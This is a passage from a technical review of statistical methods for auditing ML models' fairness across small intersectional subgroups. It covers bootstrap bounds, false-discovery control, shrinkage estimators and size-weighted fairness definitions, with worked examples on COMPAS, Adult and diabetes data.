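An auditor can't reliably correct for testing many groups by subtracting one bootstrap margin from every group's observed disparity. To set this margin, the auditor would resample the data many times, record the largest deviation across all groups each time, and take the 95th percentile as an estimate of how far the worst estimate is likely to be from the truth. The largest deviation nearly always comes from a tiny group, where the bootstrap can miss the noise entirely, as it did for the two girls in the Adult data. Even if the percentile were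 right, a group of 2,500 would get the same wide margin as a group of six.

Cherian and Candès therefore multiply each deviation by the group's share of the population and again by its share of the sample. A 100-point error for 6 people out of 5,000 then counts for about 0.0000014, while a 1-point error for half the sample counts for 0.0025. Tiny groups no longer determine the maximum, and the bootstrap can estimate its distribution. The auditor takes these steps:

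1. Draw a new sample of the same size, with replacement.
2. For each group, subtract the original disparity from the resampled one, and multiply by the group's share in the original sample and its share in the new one.
3. Record the largest result.
4. Repeat, for example 500 times, and call the 95th percentile t*.

The lower bound for each group is its observed disparity minus t*/share². Dividing by the squared share undoes the multiplication and makes the bounds far too wide. Ideally, the margin would be proportional to 1/√share, like a standard error. Halving a group's size would then widen the margin by 41%, but with this formula the margin quadruples.

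The fix is to divide each deviation by a scaling factor before taking the maximum, then multiply by the same factor when calculating the margin. If the factor is proportional to share^(3/2), the margin becomes proportional to 1/√share. But the factor is close to zero for tiny groups, so dividing by it lets them dominate the maximum again. Cherian and Candès therefore set a minimum share, p*, and use it for any group whose share is smaller. The full factor also includes an estimate of how much the measure varies between people. They recommend estimating this variation from the whole sample, because separate estimates for each group can make the bounds less reliable.

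The table shows how the margins change with group size. It assumes that a group with half the sample has a margin of 2 points without rescaling and 3 points with it, and that p* is 1%:

| Group's share of the sample | Margin without rescaling | Margin with rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 points | 3 points |
| 25% | 8 points | 4 points |
| 10% | 50 points | 7 points |
| 1% | 5,000 points | 21 points |
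| 0.5% | 20,000 points | 85 points |

Rescaling makes the bounds slightly worse for the largest groups and much better for medium-sized ones. Below the floor, the margin again quadruples each time the group's size halves. In a sample of 5,000, a floor of 1% is 50 people. The method never excludes a group for being smaller than that, but its bound for the six Hispanic women over 80 would be uninformative.

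### How well the bounds work

Cherian and Candès tested the bounds on synthetic data with one input variable, using a model that predicts a range instead of a single value. The ranges contain the true value 90% of the time on average, but they could do worse for some inputs. The researchers grouped the inputs, which run from 0 to 5, into every possible interval with endpoints at multiples of 0.1, which gives 1,275 overlapping groups. They could state with 95% confidence that the ranges contained the true value at least 80.2% of the time in every interval of width 1, and at least 83.0% in every interval of width 2. An interval of width 1 covers a fifth of the span from 0 to 5, so these groups are probably large for an intersectional audit.

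The guarantee is exact only in large samples. In simulations with rescaled 90% bounds, all the bounds held at once in 81% to 87% of trials with 100 to 400 data points, and in 88% to 91% of trials with 1,600. With 1,600 data points, rescaling roughly doubled the share of acceptable groups that the method could certify, from 38% to 74% in one setting.

*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* reports worse results for the version without rescaling. With two to ten groups, that version's 95% confidence regions contained the true disparities in only 89% to 93% of simulations. The shortfall didn't shrink as the sample grew from 2,000 to 8,000, although in theory it should have, so it may come from how Tang and colleagues implemented the method. Their own alternative had coverage close to 95%, and one version of it ran more than a thousand times faster.

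### Flagging groups in the COMPAS data

To flag groups, Cherian and Candès calculate a bootstrap p-value for each one and apply Benjamini-Hochberg. They used COMPAS records for 6,781 defendants and formed subgroups by race, sex and age. The article reports 58 subgroups in one place and 48 in another. They limited the false discovery rate to 10% and looked for groups whose false positive rate was more than 5 percentage points above average, meaning that the system had wrongly labelled unusually many of their members high-risk.

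The method flagged younger African-American defendants and nearly every subgroup of people under 25. An audit by race alone would have found the disparity for African-American defendants but missed that it was concentrated among the young and extended to young people of other races.

They also looked for groups with a low positive predictive value, which is the share of people labelled high-risk who reoffend. The method flagged three groups as more than 5 points below average: women, women under 25, and white women under 25. Each group contains the next, so the three flags could reflect a single disparity among young white women. Overlap makes a false discovery rate harder to interpret, because one real gap can produce several correct flags and so lower the share of flags that are false.

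*Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* reports larger deficits in a later analysis of COMPAS. At the 90% level, the positive predictive value was at least 15.4 points below average for white women under 25 and at least 12.1 points below for white women over 45, a group of only 27. The 90% level applies to each bound separately, not to all of them together. With a dozen independent 90% bounds, there is a 72% chance that at least one is wrong, so the most striking results deserve some suspicion.

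Cherian and Candès prove that flagging controls the false discovery rate in large samples if the target is known in advance and no group's share or variation is close to zero. The proof also requires that either the groups don't overlap or the measure is a yes-or-no outcome for each person. With yes-or-no outcomes, the p-values of overlapping groups tend to rise and fall together, and Benjamini-Hochberg remains valid under that kind of dependence.

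They expect the method to work more widely, and tested it on Californian census data with 89 subgroups. With the limit set at 10%, the actual false discovery rate never exceeded 4.5%, even for two tasks that did not meet the conditions. A low rate alone does not show that a method is useful, because a method that flagged nothing would have a rate of zero.

The condition on small groups matters most in an intersectional audit. Suppose only two members of a group did not reoffend, and the system labelled both high-risk. The bootstrap estimate would again show almost no noise, so the p-value would be very small and Benjamini-Hochberg would flag the group. Yet a true false positive rate of 35% would produce the same result 12% of the time. Using exact p-values for the smallest groups avoids this problem.

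### Infinitely many groups

An auditor may want to check every possible age range, or every combination of age and income ranges. With continuous variables there are infinitely many such groups, so a Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of groups, can't be used. The bounds from Cherian and Candès still work if the family of groups has a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of points from which the family can pick out every subset. Age ranges have a VC dimension of 2, because they can pick out any subset of two different ages, but can't pick out the youngest and oldest of three without the middle one. Combinations of age and income ranges form rectangles, which also have a finite VC dimension.

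Finding the largest deviation over an infinite family is often impractical, because the computer has to repeat the search for every bootstrap sample. Cherian and Candès suggest using a grid of endpoints, as they did for the 1,275 intervals. An audit of that many groups with 1,600 data points took under seven seconds on a laptop. They also extend the bounds to smooth weightings, in which a person can count partly towards a group.

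### Searching for the worst group

Many auditors look for the group with the worst result and then test only that group. This doesn't protect against false alarms if they use the same data for both steps. If an auditor picks the cell with the strongest evidence of disadvantage out of 32 and applies a one-sided test, a perfectly fair model fails 81% of the time, the same as if the auditor had tested every cell. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026) avoids this by testing every pair of groups, not only the pair with the largest gap, and applying Holm's correction to all of them.

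Search algorithms have the same problem on a larger scale. *FairTree* (2026) presents a search method that uses a Bonferroni correction and kept its false positive rate near 5% in simulations. SliceLine, an existing search algorithm, had a severely inflated false positive rate after the researchers tuned it to detect real differences.

*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) compares both predefined and newly discovered subgroups with everyone else and applies a Bonferroni correction. Such a correction has to count every group the search considered, unless the discovery used separate data, in which case counting only the final comparisons is enough. If an algorithm examined 10,000 groups in the same data used for testing and reported 10, dividing the 0.05 significance threshold by 10 would be far too lenient.

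When the number of candidate groups is huge or unknown, auditors usually split the data. For infinite families of groups, Cherian and Candès recommend a two-step procedure that generalises one from Moritz von Zahn and co-authors. The auditor first uses one part of the data to find a short list of groups, for example by fitting a decision tree to the model's errors and treating each leaf as a group. The auditor then calculates p-values for those groups from the second part and applies Benjamini-Hochberg. Because the search doesn't use the second part, it can't bias those p-values or add false alarms.

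Splitting the data evenly between searching for a group and testing it halves every group, so the test needs twice as many people as it would without the search. A Bonferroni correction for 32 cells also roughly doubles the number needed, so splitting has no advantage there, and the search in the first half may pick the wrong group. For the 59,048 subgroups that ten yes-or-no attributes produce, the correction requires about 4.2 times as many people, so splitting becomes the better choice.

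Splitting is least useful for the smallest groups. Splitting the six Hispanic women over 80 would leave about three in each half, too few to discover a disparity in one or confirm it in the other. The auditor also has to keep all of a person's records in the same half, because otherwise a patient with unusually bad results by chance could contribute to the same apparent disparity in both halves. The auditor must split only once, because trying new splits until a group reaches significance is another search on the same data.

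## Estimating small groups by borrowing from larger ones

The diabetes sample includes only six Hispanic women over 80, too few for a precise estimate of the model's error rate in that group, but an auditor can also use data from the other 4,994 patients. If the model makes errors on about 20% of patients in nearly every other group, an error rate of 50% among these six women is probably due to chance. Shrinkage uses this information to move a noisy subgroup estimate towards a value predicted from other data.

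### How shrinkage works

Empirical Bayes is a common form of shrinkage. It assumes that the groups' true rates are normally distributed around an average μ with standard deviation τ, and it estimates μ and τ from the audit data. If a group's observed rate is Z, with standard error σ, then

estimate = μ + τ²/(τ² + σ²) × (Z − μ)

The fraction is the share of the group's observed departure from the average that the auditor keeps. Suppose the overall error rate is 20%, the true rates have a standard deviation of 5 points, and a group's observed error rate is 50%. Calculating the standard error from the overall rate gives:

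| People in group | Standard error | Share kept | Estimate | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 16.3 points | 9% | 22.6% | 13% to 32% |
| 60 | 5.2 points | 48% | 34.5% | 27% to 42% |
| 600 | 1.6 points | 90% | 47.1% | 44% to 50% |

The share kept here is n/(n + 64), because the sampling variance equals τ² when a group has 64 people. The estimate is the same as if the auditor had added 64 imaginary people with a 20% error rate to the group. *Auditing and Achieving Intersectional Fairness in Classification Problems* (Morina, Oliinyk and colleagues, 2019) uses a formula of this kind to smooth subgroup rates, but the auditor has to choose how many imaginary people to add. *MESD* (2026) applies the weight n/(n + λ) to the stability of a model's explanations within each subgroup.

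To estimate τ², Herlihy and colleagues measure how much the observed rates vary and subtract the variation that sampling noise would produce, much like Cochran's correction for the variance across groups. If the rates vary no more than that, the estimate of τ is zero and every group gets the same estimated rate. The audit would then report no disparity, even if the groups were too small to reveal one.

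The older James-Stein estimator moves every group's raw rate the same fraction of the way towards the groups' average, regardless of group size. With at least four groups and equal, known variances, this gives a lower expected total squared error than the raw rates, whatever the true rates are. The guarantee covers only the total, so the estimate for a particular group can still be less accurate than its raw rate.

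### Structured regression

Shrinking every group towards the overall average ignores what an auditor knows about related groups. Results for other women, other Hispanic patients and other people over 80 should be more relevant to Hispanic women over 80 than results for young white men. Herlihy and colleagues therefore predict each cell's rate with a regression:

cell's rate = common rate + attribute effects + cell effect + effects of other factors

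For the diabetes data, the model has ten attribute effects, one for each race, age band and gender, and 32 cell effects. Seven other features describe the patients in each cell, including their average number of hospital stays in the previous year and the share readmitted within 30 days. The cell effects let the model fit any set of rates exactly, even those that the attributes predict badly.

The regression chooses the effects that minimise

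Σ (predicted rate − observed rate)²/σₐ² + λ × (sum of the sizes of all effects)

The first part sums the squared errors across cells, each divided by the variance of that cell's observed rate. Herlihy and colleagues set this variance to σ²/n, with one σ² for all cells, because separate variance estimates are unreliable in tiny groups. A cell of 600 people therefore gets 100 times the weight of a cell of six.

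The second part is a lasso penalty of strength λ, which discourages large effects and sets many of them to exactly zero. The method returns the raw rates when λ is zero and gives every cell the same rate when λ is very large. Herlihy and colleagues choose λ by cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the regression to nine-tenths of the data and checks its predictions on the rest.

The penalty affects small cells most. With the other effects held fixed, a cell gets its own effect only if its observed rate differs from the prediction by more than λσ²/(2n). If that threshold is 1 percentage point for a cell of 600, it is 10 points for a cell of 60 and 100 points for a cell of 6. Estimates for the smallest cells therefore depend almost entirely on their attributes and the other features.

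Lasso estimates are biased, so an ordinary bootstrap gives intervals that are too narrow. Herlihy and colleagues use a two-stage method instead. The lasso first selects the important effects, and a second regression then penalises only the others. To get an interval, they repeatedly add resampled prediction errors to the fitted rates and rerun both stages.

### Results on the diabetes data

Herlihy and colleagues needed true rates to compare the methods against, so they treated 73,988 hospital admissions as the whole population. They drew 20 samples of 5,000 and estimated six performance measures for each cell.

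They compared structured regression with the raw rates, James-Stein, empirical Bayes and an earlier method from *Model-based metrics* (Miller, Gatys and colleagues, 2021). The earlier method models the distribution of a system's risk scores given each person's group, outcome and other characteristics, then simulates scores from that distribution and calculates the error rates from them. Scores contain more information than yes-or-no decisions. If the referral threshold is 50%, for example, patients scoring 49% and 5% both count as unreferred, but their scores show how close each came to a referral.

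Structured regression, James-Stein and empirical Bayes were all much more accurate than the raw rates, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. Structured regression tended to do best for these small groups, while empirical Bayes was slightly better for larger ones. Since the three methods performed similarly, most of the benefit seems to come from shrinkage rather than from the more elaborate regression.

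Model-based metrics were less accurate than all three, and their confidence intervals contained the true rates much less often than stated. Miller and colleagues had found their method more accurate than raw rates for small groups, including on a hospital readmission task. Coverage may have been poor because Herlihy and colleagues gave model-based metrics the attributes but no separate effects for the 32 cells, so the method could not fit a cell that departed from the pattern.

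The intervals from structured regression had close to the right coverage and were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones. Narrowing the standard intervals by 20% would otherwise take about 56% more patients. For a group of six people with a true rate of 20%, that reduction would narrow the usual margin from about 32 percentage points either way to 26, so the auditor would still know very little about the group. Coverage was averaged across all cells, so an unusual cell could have worse coverage than the average.

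### Borrowing from other organisations

*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) presents a related method that gives each kind of effect its own typical size. If error rates vary a lot with age but little with sex, the method shrinks the sex effects more. It chooses these sizes with a formula that estimates the total error directly from the observed rates, so it doesn't have to set data aside for cross-validation.

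SureMap was more accurate than structured regression on a version of the diabetes data and on the Adult data, where Llama 3 70B predicted people's incomes. The gains were largest for small groups. On speech recognition data, SureMap performed about as well as a version of the James-Stein estimator.

Organisations that use the same AI system can also combine their results by sharing only each group's average and size. Khodak and colleagues trained an income model on Californian census data and evaluated it in 50 other states and territories. With a tenth of the data, combining results across places roughly halved the typical error compared with the raw rates and improved the estimates in 48 of the 50. Sharing results from just two places was better than analysing each separately.

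### Many recordings of few speakers

The sample size in any of these methods has to reflect how much independent information a group provides. Herlihy and colleagues used their 4,282 speech snippets from 105 speakers to compare the word error rates of systems from Google, IBM, Amazon, Microsoft and Apple. The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken.

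Snippets from one speaker share an accent, a voice and often a microphone. After 40 snippets from the same person, another one adds little information about how the system handles other people. If each speaker provides m snippets and ρ is the correlation between error rates for snippets from the same speaker, the variance of the average is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent snippets. There are about 41 snippets per speaker here, so the sample is equivalent to:

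| Correlation within a speaker | Equivalent number of independent snippets |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4,282 |
| 0.1 | 860 |
| 0.3 | 331 |
| 1 | 105 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 makes the effective sample four-fifths smaller than it appears. Collecting more snippets from the same people can't reduce the uncertainty below a limit set by the number of speakers.

Herlihy and colleagues first treated every snippet as independent and found that word error rates were highest for Black men, followed by Black women, white men and white women. They then averaged each speaker's snippets so that each speaker counted once. This made each group much smaller, so the confidence intervals became much wider and structured regression moved the estimates further towards the average.

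### Testing for harm beyond the sum

Structured regression also suggests a way to test whether an intersectional group has a problem of its own. Suppose a speech system's word error rate is 10% for white men, 15% for white women and 20% for Black men. Being a woman adds 5 points and being Black adds 10, so if these effects add, the expected rate for Black women is 25%. A higher rate would indicate harm beyond the sum of the two effects.

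Herlihy and colleagues fit one regression with separate effects for race and gender, and another that also includes an effect for their combination (an interaction). They then use an F-test to check whether the interaction improves the fit by more than chance would explain. They omit the lasso penalty and the full set of cell effects for this test, because a model that reproduces every observed rate leaves no error to compare.

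When they treated snippets as independent, they found a significant interaction (p < 0.001). When they counted each speaker once, race and gender remained significant but the interaction did not. They concluded that the data support separate race and gender effects but can't show whether there is also an interaction.

Interactions are hard to detect because estimating one requires the rates of all four groups. With equal groups, the standard error of an interaction is twice that of the average effect of race or gender, so detecting an interaction of the same size requires four times as many people. For an error rate near 20%, an auditor would need about 500 people in each of the four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting 10 points of extra harm. With 26 people in each group, the extra harm would have to be about 44 points for the auditor to have the same chance of detecting it. A non-significant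 interaction in a small audit is therefore weak evidence that the harms are only additive.

The diabetes data show the same problem with a simpler question, whether false negative rates differ between groups. The false negative rate here is the share of readmitted patients the model had failed to refer. Herlihy and colleagues found no significant differences, which they attributed to a lack of data rather than equal performance because the confidence intervals were so wide.

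The test can also give false alarms. Herlihy and colleagues created four artificial versions of the diabetes data with known patterns. The test correctly found an interaction between age and race in the version that had one. But it found a highly significant interaction in a version where only the number of diagnoses mattered, even though the regression included that number. This may be because the regression used each group's average in the sample, while the artificial results depended on the group's average in the full population.

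The expected rate also depends on the scale. If the effects multiply instead of adding, the expected rate for Black women in the example is 30%, and if they add on the log-odds scale, it is 28%. An observed rate of 30% would therefore count as extra harm on the log-odds scale but not on the multiplicative one, so the auditor should choose the scale before seeing the results.

### Bayesian models of intersectional rates

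Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness*, use a hierarchical model that predicts each cell's rate from its attributes on the log-odds scale, then allows the cell to depart from the prediction if it has enough data to justify this. The model estimates the usual size of these departures from all the cells together.

They tested several models by estimating disparity from 1% of the Adult and COMPAS data. Their disparity measure is the logarithm of the largest ratio between any two groups' rates. Since nobody knows the true disparity, they compared each result with the median estimate from samples as large as the full dataset. The average errors were:

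| Method | Adult | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| Raw rates | 2.105 | 0.541 |
| Simple smoothing | 0.740 | 0.485 |
| Bayesian model, attributes only | 0.572 | 0.208 |
| Bayesian model, attributes and cell departures | 0.341 | 0.393 |

An error of 2.105 on this scale means the ratio is wrong by a factor of about eight, while an error of 0.341 means it is wrong by a factor of 1.4. Allowing cell departures made estimates more accurate on Adult but less accurate on COMPAS, so the extra flexibility doesn't always improve accuracy when data are scarce.

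The order of calculation also matters. A Bayesian model produces many plausible sets of rates, and Foulds and colleagues got more accurate results by averaging the rates across these sets before calculating the disparity. When they calculated the disparity separately for each set, the typical value was sometimes far from the truth. This resembles the bias in summary measures, since each set contains noise that can exaggerate the largest ratio.

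Morina and colleagues note that the hierarchical models need careful tuning and more computation than simple smoothing. Himmelreich and colleagues object that Bayesian estimates don't support the same statistical analysis and ethical evaluation as confidence intervals. Bayesian models do provide credible intervals, but for small groups these depend heavily on the prior. In one of the tests by Foulds and colleagues, the range of disparities from simple smoothing did not include the true value.

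### Bounds from single-attribute rates

An auditor can also estimate a small group's rate without using any data from that group. In *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*, Molina and Loiseau (2022) show that the estimate is exact if the attributes are unrelated both in the population and among people who receive the same decision. The small group's rate then equals the overall rate multiplied by the ratio of each attribute's rate to the overall rate. For example, if a model selects 20% of everyone, 16% of women and 10% of people over 80, it selects 20% × 0.8 × 0.5 = 8% of women over 80.

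Real data rarely meet these conditions. The model in the earlier example selected 70% of lighter-skinned women and darker-skinned men but 30% of the other two groups. Gender and skin tone were unrelated in the population but related among the people selected. The selection rate was 50% for each gender and each skin tone, so the formula predicts 50% for all four groups and misses the disparity.

Molina and Loiseau therefore add a margin based on s*, which measures how far the data are from meeting the conditions. They bound the logarithm of the ratio between two groups' rates by the value from the formula plus 2√2 × s*/√δ, and this bound can fail for a share δ of comparisons. If δ is 10% and s* is only 0.1, the margin is 0.89, which multiplies the bound on the ratio by 2.4.

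They tested the method on a model that predicts poverty, using 1990 US census records for about 2.5 million people and 12 sets of eight attributes. The formula came reasonably close to the true disparity on average, but they call their bounds "not very effective". The approximation improved when they combined related attributes that had enough data and treated each combination as a single attribute.

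Himmelreich and colleagues object to such allowances on methodological grounds. The definition is supposed to measure equality, but it permits severe discrimination against a few people if they are a small enough share of the population, so it applies the idea of equality inconsistently.

### Unlabelled and synthetic data

Hospitals often have many more records than confirmed diagnoses. In *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?* (2020), Ji, Smyth and Steyvers developed a Bayesian method that uses a small labelled sample to estimate the outcomes of unlabelled people in each group. Gao and Gronsbell (2025), in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, present a version that depends less on the model being right. It has three steps:

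1. In each group, use the labelled records to predict the outcome from the model's score, its decision and other characteristics such as age.
2. Calculate this predicted probability for every unlabelled person in the group.
3. Calculate the error rates, counting someone with a 30% probability of having the condition as 0.3 of a patient with it.

Including the score and the decision in the regression makes the prediction errors average out among selected and unselected people. Therefore, the estimated error rates are correct in large samples even if the prediction model is wrong.

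Gao and Gronsbell audited a system that identifies depression from hospital discharge notes. They had labels for 872 patients and none for another 28,766. Their method cut the variance of the estimated gaps between white and non-white patients by at least 43.5%, about the same effect as having 77% more labels.

They also showed how the earlier method can fail. In a simulation that violated its assumptions, its 95% intervals contained the true gap only about 70% of the time with 400 labels and less than 40% of the time with 1,000. The extra labels made the intervals narrower but left them centred on the wrong value.

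The method from Gao and Gronsbell compares only two groups and assumes the labelled patients are a random sample. Coverage fell when they used 100 labels, with about 40 in the smaller group. Most cells in an intersectional audit would have fewer labels than that, so the method doesn't yet solve the problem of very small groups.

Another approach is to create artificial test cases. Van Breugel, Seedat and colleagues (2023), in *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, train a generative model on the real test data and use it to produce many synthetic members of a small group. They report that this gave more accurate estimates of performance on minority subgroups than the real test data alone.

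The synthetic people add no new information about the group. The generative model learns relationships from the whole dataset and applies them to the few real members, so this too is a form of borrowing. A standard error based on 10,000 synthetic patients would be meaningless if the group had only six real patients. Van Breugel and colleagues instead train several generative models and measure how much their results differ. But this comparison would miss any error that all the models share.

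### When pooling hides a distinct harm

Intersectional audits look for groups whose treatment can't be predicted from their separate attributes. Pooling moves the estimates for small groups towards that prediction, so it could hide the harm the auditor wants to find. Khodak and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates are biased towards less disparity and could make a system look fairer than it is.

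Whether a distinct harm still shows in the estimates depends on how common such harms are. Suppose the attributes predict a selection rate of 50% for every cell, but the true rates are all 30% or 70%. An auditor with many such cells would estimate the typical departure from the prediction at about 20 points. Empirical Bayes would keep 53% of a six-person cell's departure, so a cell with an observed rate of 30% would get an estimate of 39%, which understates the disparity but still shows it.

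When only one small cell differs from the rest, borrowing can pull its estimate almost all the way to the rate of the others. Suppose 31 cells of about 160 people each have a true error rate of 20%, and one cell of six people has a true rate of 50%. The small cell has so little weight that it would raise the estimated spread across cells to only about 1 percentage point on average. With a spread of 1 point and three errors among the six people, the cell's estimated error rate would be 20.1%.

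The experiments don't rule out this kind of failure, because they mostly report errors averaged across groups. Khodak and colleagues also measured accuracy only for groups with at least 40 people in the full data. In one of their tests, the overall average and single-attribute effects provided most of the benefit, and adding effects for pairs of attributes made the estimates slightly worse. This result is a good reason to expect simple patterns in typical groups, but it provides little evidence about rare exceptions.

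An auditor couldn't reliably detect the harm from the raw rate in a group of six either. If the true error rate were 20%, a group that size would have three or more errors about 10% of the time, and the exact 95% interval for three errors runs from 12% to 88%. The greater danger of shrinkage is false confidence. In the first example, the credible interval after shrinkage was 13% to 32%, which excludes a rate of 50% because of an assumption about how much groups differ, not because of the data from this group.

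Pooling can hide strong evidence that a group differs from the others. In a group of 60 people, an observed error rate of 50% is almost six standard errors above the 20% average, yet shrinkage lowers the estimate to 34.5%, with an interval of 27% to 42%. The auditor can detect this by checking whether the group fits the model's assumptions. Under the model, observed rates for groups of 60 have a standard deviation of √(5² + 5.2²), or 7.2 points, around the average. A rate 30 points above average is more than four of these standard deviations away, so the assumption that this group resembles the others is probably wrong.

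Miller and colleagues build a similar check into their method and recommend returning to the raw rates if no model fits well. Publishing each group's raw rate and size beside its pooled estimate would let readers make the check themselves. The check can't help much with the group of six, whose observed rate is only 1.8 standard deviations from the average. The auditor needs data on more patients from that group to find out whether the model really fails half of them.

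## Fairness definitions that take group size into account

Shrinkage changes how an auditor estimates a small group's rate. Some researchers have instead changed the definition of fairness to account for the limited data on small groups.

### Weighting gaps by group size

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, wanted to rule out models that look fair by race and by gender but not for combinations of the two, like the one in the earlier cancellation example. They could not require equal rates for every conceivable group, because any imperfect model is unfair to the group made up of the people it misclassified. They therefore consider only groups that a limited family of rules can pick out from the protected attributes, and they multiply each group's gap by its share of the population. A model is fair if, for every such group,

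share of population × |group's selection rate − overall selection rate| ≤ γ

where γ is a tolerance the auditor chooses. A second version compares false positive rates. It weights each gap by the share of the population that belongs to the group and doesn't have the outcome.

The weighting makes the quantity easy to estimate. If a model selects 20% of 5,000 patients, the standard error of the gap for a group of six is about 16 percentage points. Multiplying by the group's 0.12% share of the patients reduces this to 0.02 points. Kearns and colleagues prove that in a large enough sample, the observed weighted gaps are close to the true ones for all groups at once, however small the smallest is.

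But the same multiplication lets small groups have enormous gaps. With a tolerance of 0.01, the limits are:

| Group's share of the population | Largest gap allowed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 points |
| 10% | 10 points |
| 2% | 50 points |
| Below 1% | No limit |

No gap can exceed 100 points, so a group with less than 1% of the population has no protection. The cutoff is higher when a model selects few people. If it selects 20% of people overall, rejecting everyone in a group creates a gap of only 20 points, so the definition allows this for any group with up to 5% of the population. In the diabetes data, 5% is 250 patients, more than the average cell's 156.

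Molina and Loiseau add that decision makers may find the weighted measure hard to interpret. They consider a population with one group of 1% and 990 groups of 0.1% each. Suppose a model accepts everyone in half of the small groups, nobody in the other half, and half of the larger group. Each small group has a gap of 50 points, but its weighted gap is 0.0005, a twentieth of the tolerance. Checking broader subgroups would catch this pattern only if the rejected groups shared an attribute.

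*A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning* (2023) and *Fair Without Leveling Down* (2023) also object that the weighting may fail to protect small groups. The definition is still standard, and *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) presents both versions of it.

### Three demands on a fairness definition

Himmelreich and colleagues propose three demands that any definition for intersectional groups should meet:

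- **Minimal justice:** The standard must not be lower for some groups, such as those that have historically faced discrimination. It need not be higher for them either.
- **Consistent conceptualisation:** The formula must apply one idea of fairness, such as equality, to everyone.
- **Incentive compatibility:** The definition must not reward an organisation for avoiding data collection or for making predictions it knows to be wrong.

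Size weighting fails the first demand if the small groups include disadvantaged ones, because it allows a group a tenth the size of another to have a gap ten times as large. Himmelreich and colleagues point out that disadvantaged people are often underrepresented in data, so a group that looks small in an audit may be large in the population.

On the second demand, their earlier objection to Molina and Loiseau's definition seems to apply to size weighting too. Size weighting is consistent only if fairness means limiting the total amount of unequal treatment. On that reading, the weighted gap is the share of the population whose decisions would have to change for the group to match the overall rate. *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (Foulds, Islam and colleagues, 2018) connects this idea to total utilitarianism, which can accept harm to a small group for a larger benefit to everyone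 else.

For the third demand, Himmelreich and colleagues imagine a model that is 85% accurate overall but 15% accurate for one group. If the group is 1% of the data, its weighted gap is 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007, which is within a tolerance of 0.01. If the organisation collects more data on the group until it makes up 20% of the data, the weighted gap becomes 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 (the paper misprints this as 0.014), and the model fails. This calculation keeps overall accuracy at 85%, but it would fall to about 72% as the group grew. The weighted gap would then be 0.11, and the model would still fail.

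They also tested this on four datasets, using groups that made up at most 10% of the records. When they added records from one small group at a time, that group's weighted gap rose in every case in the Adult data and a bank dataset, and rose at least initially in nearly every case in a medical survey and the Titanic passenger list. When they enlarged the whole dataset instead, the weighted gaps stayed level or tended to fall.

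### The case for size weighting

The incentive problem comes from using a group's share of the sample as its weight. Kearns and colleagues define the weight as the group's share of the population, which doesn't change when an auditor collects more records. An auditor who oversamples a rare group can use its known population share as the weight, so the extra data only make the estimate more precise.

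Size weighting also guarantees no more than the data can support. Foulds and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for unweighted rates, but it requires enough people in every group. For Hispanic women over 80, as calculated earlier, that could mean a sample of hundreds of thousands of patients. Changing the definition doesn't reduce the sample needed to measure such small groups precisely, so most audits could not verify a definition that required precise equality for them.

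This defends the calculation but doesn't justify calling the model fair to everyone. If a model passes with a tolerance of 0.01, no disparity in any group checked amounts to more than 1% of the population's decisions. Lowering the tolerance doesn't solve the problem. To limit the gap for Hispanic women over 80 to 50 points, the auditor would need a tolerance of 0.0006. That would limit the gap for a group with half the population to 0.12 points, well below the gap's standard error of about 0.6 points in a sample of 5,000. Setting a minimum group size and a maximum gap separately would at least make clear which groups the audit leaves out.

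### Two burdens of proof

As alternatives, Himmelreich and colleagues suggest the two tests mentioned earlier, which require a minimum accuracy, c, for every group. Both replace equality with sufficiency, the idea that everyone should have enough. If c is 80%, a model that is 99% accurate for one group and 81% accurate for another is acceptable.

The optimist's rule presumes that a model is fair until the data show otherwise. The pessimist's rule presumes that it is unfair. For a group of n people with observed accuracy m, the limits are:

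optimist's limit = m + 1.64 × √(m(1 − m)/n)

pessimist's limit = m − 1.64 × √(m(1 − m)/n)

A model passes if the relevant limit is at least c for every group. Its fairness score is the highest c at which it would pass, which is the lowest limit of any group. If a model is 80% accurate in two groups of different sizes, the results are:

| | 25 people | 2,500 people |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 8 points | 0.8 points |
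| Optimist's limit | 93.1% | 81.3% |
| Pessimist's limit | 66.9% | 78.7% |

In an audit of both groups, the model would score 81.3% under the optimist's rule, where the large group determines the score, and 66.9% under the pessimist's rule, where the small group does. Benchmark results show the same pattern. On COMPAS, the optimist's score depended on 1,563 African-American men aged 25 to 45, and the pessimist's on six Native American men in the same age range.

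Both rules use the same c for every group, so they meet the first two demands. But in practice the optimist's rule gives small groups little protection. With a minimum accuracy of 80% and a group of 25 people, it fails a model only if at least nine predictions are wrong. The pessimist's rule passes a model only if at most two are wrong, so a model with a true accuracy of 90% would pass for this group only about 54% of the time.

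The formulas also have the faults of the Wald interval. If a model is right about the only member of a group, both limits are 100%, so even the pessimist's rule gives a score of 100%. In one dataset, the pessimist's score came from a single Hawaiian girl and was an impossible −10.6%. Exact limits would fix both problems, but then a group would need at least 14 members to pass at 80%, even with no errors. A quarter of the cells in the diabetes data have fewer than 10 patients, so every model would fail.

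Himmelreich and colleagues suggest choosing between the rules based on the application's risks. A presumption of unfairness makes sense where a bad model could do serious harm, but an auditor has to decide in advance what to do about groups that are too small to pass. Huang and Hooker's equivalence test also requires evidence of fairness, but its third verdict, "insufficient information", distinguishes a lack of data from evidence of harm.

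The rules also create different incentives for collecting test data. If an organisation collects more data on a group of 25 and accuracy for that group stays at 80%, the optimist's limit falls from 93.1% towards 80%, while the pessimist's limit rises from 66.9%. The optimist's rule therefore discourages the organisation from collecting more data.

Himmelreich and colleagues tested whether the optimist's rule discourages data collection, using 18 benchmark datasets. They trained models on between 10% and 100% of the records from the group that set the score. Both scores tended to rise as they added data, so they concluded that the rule did not have this effect on these datasets.

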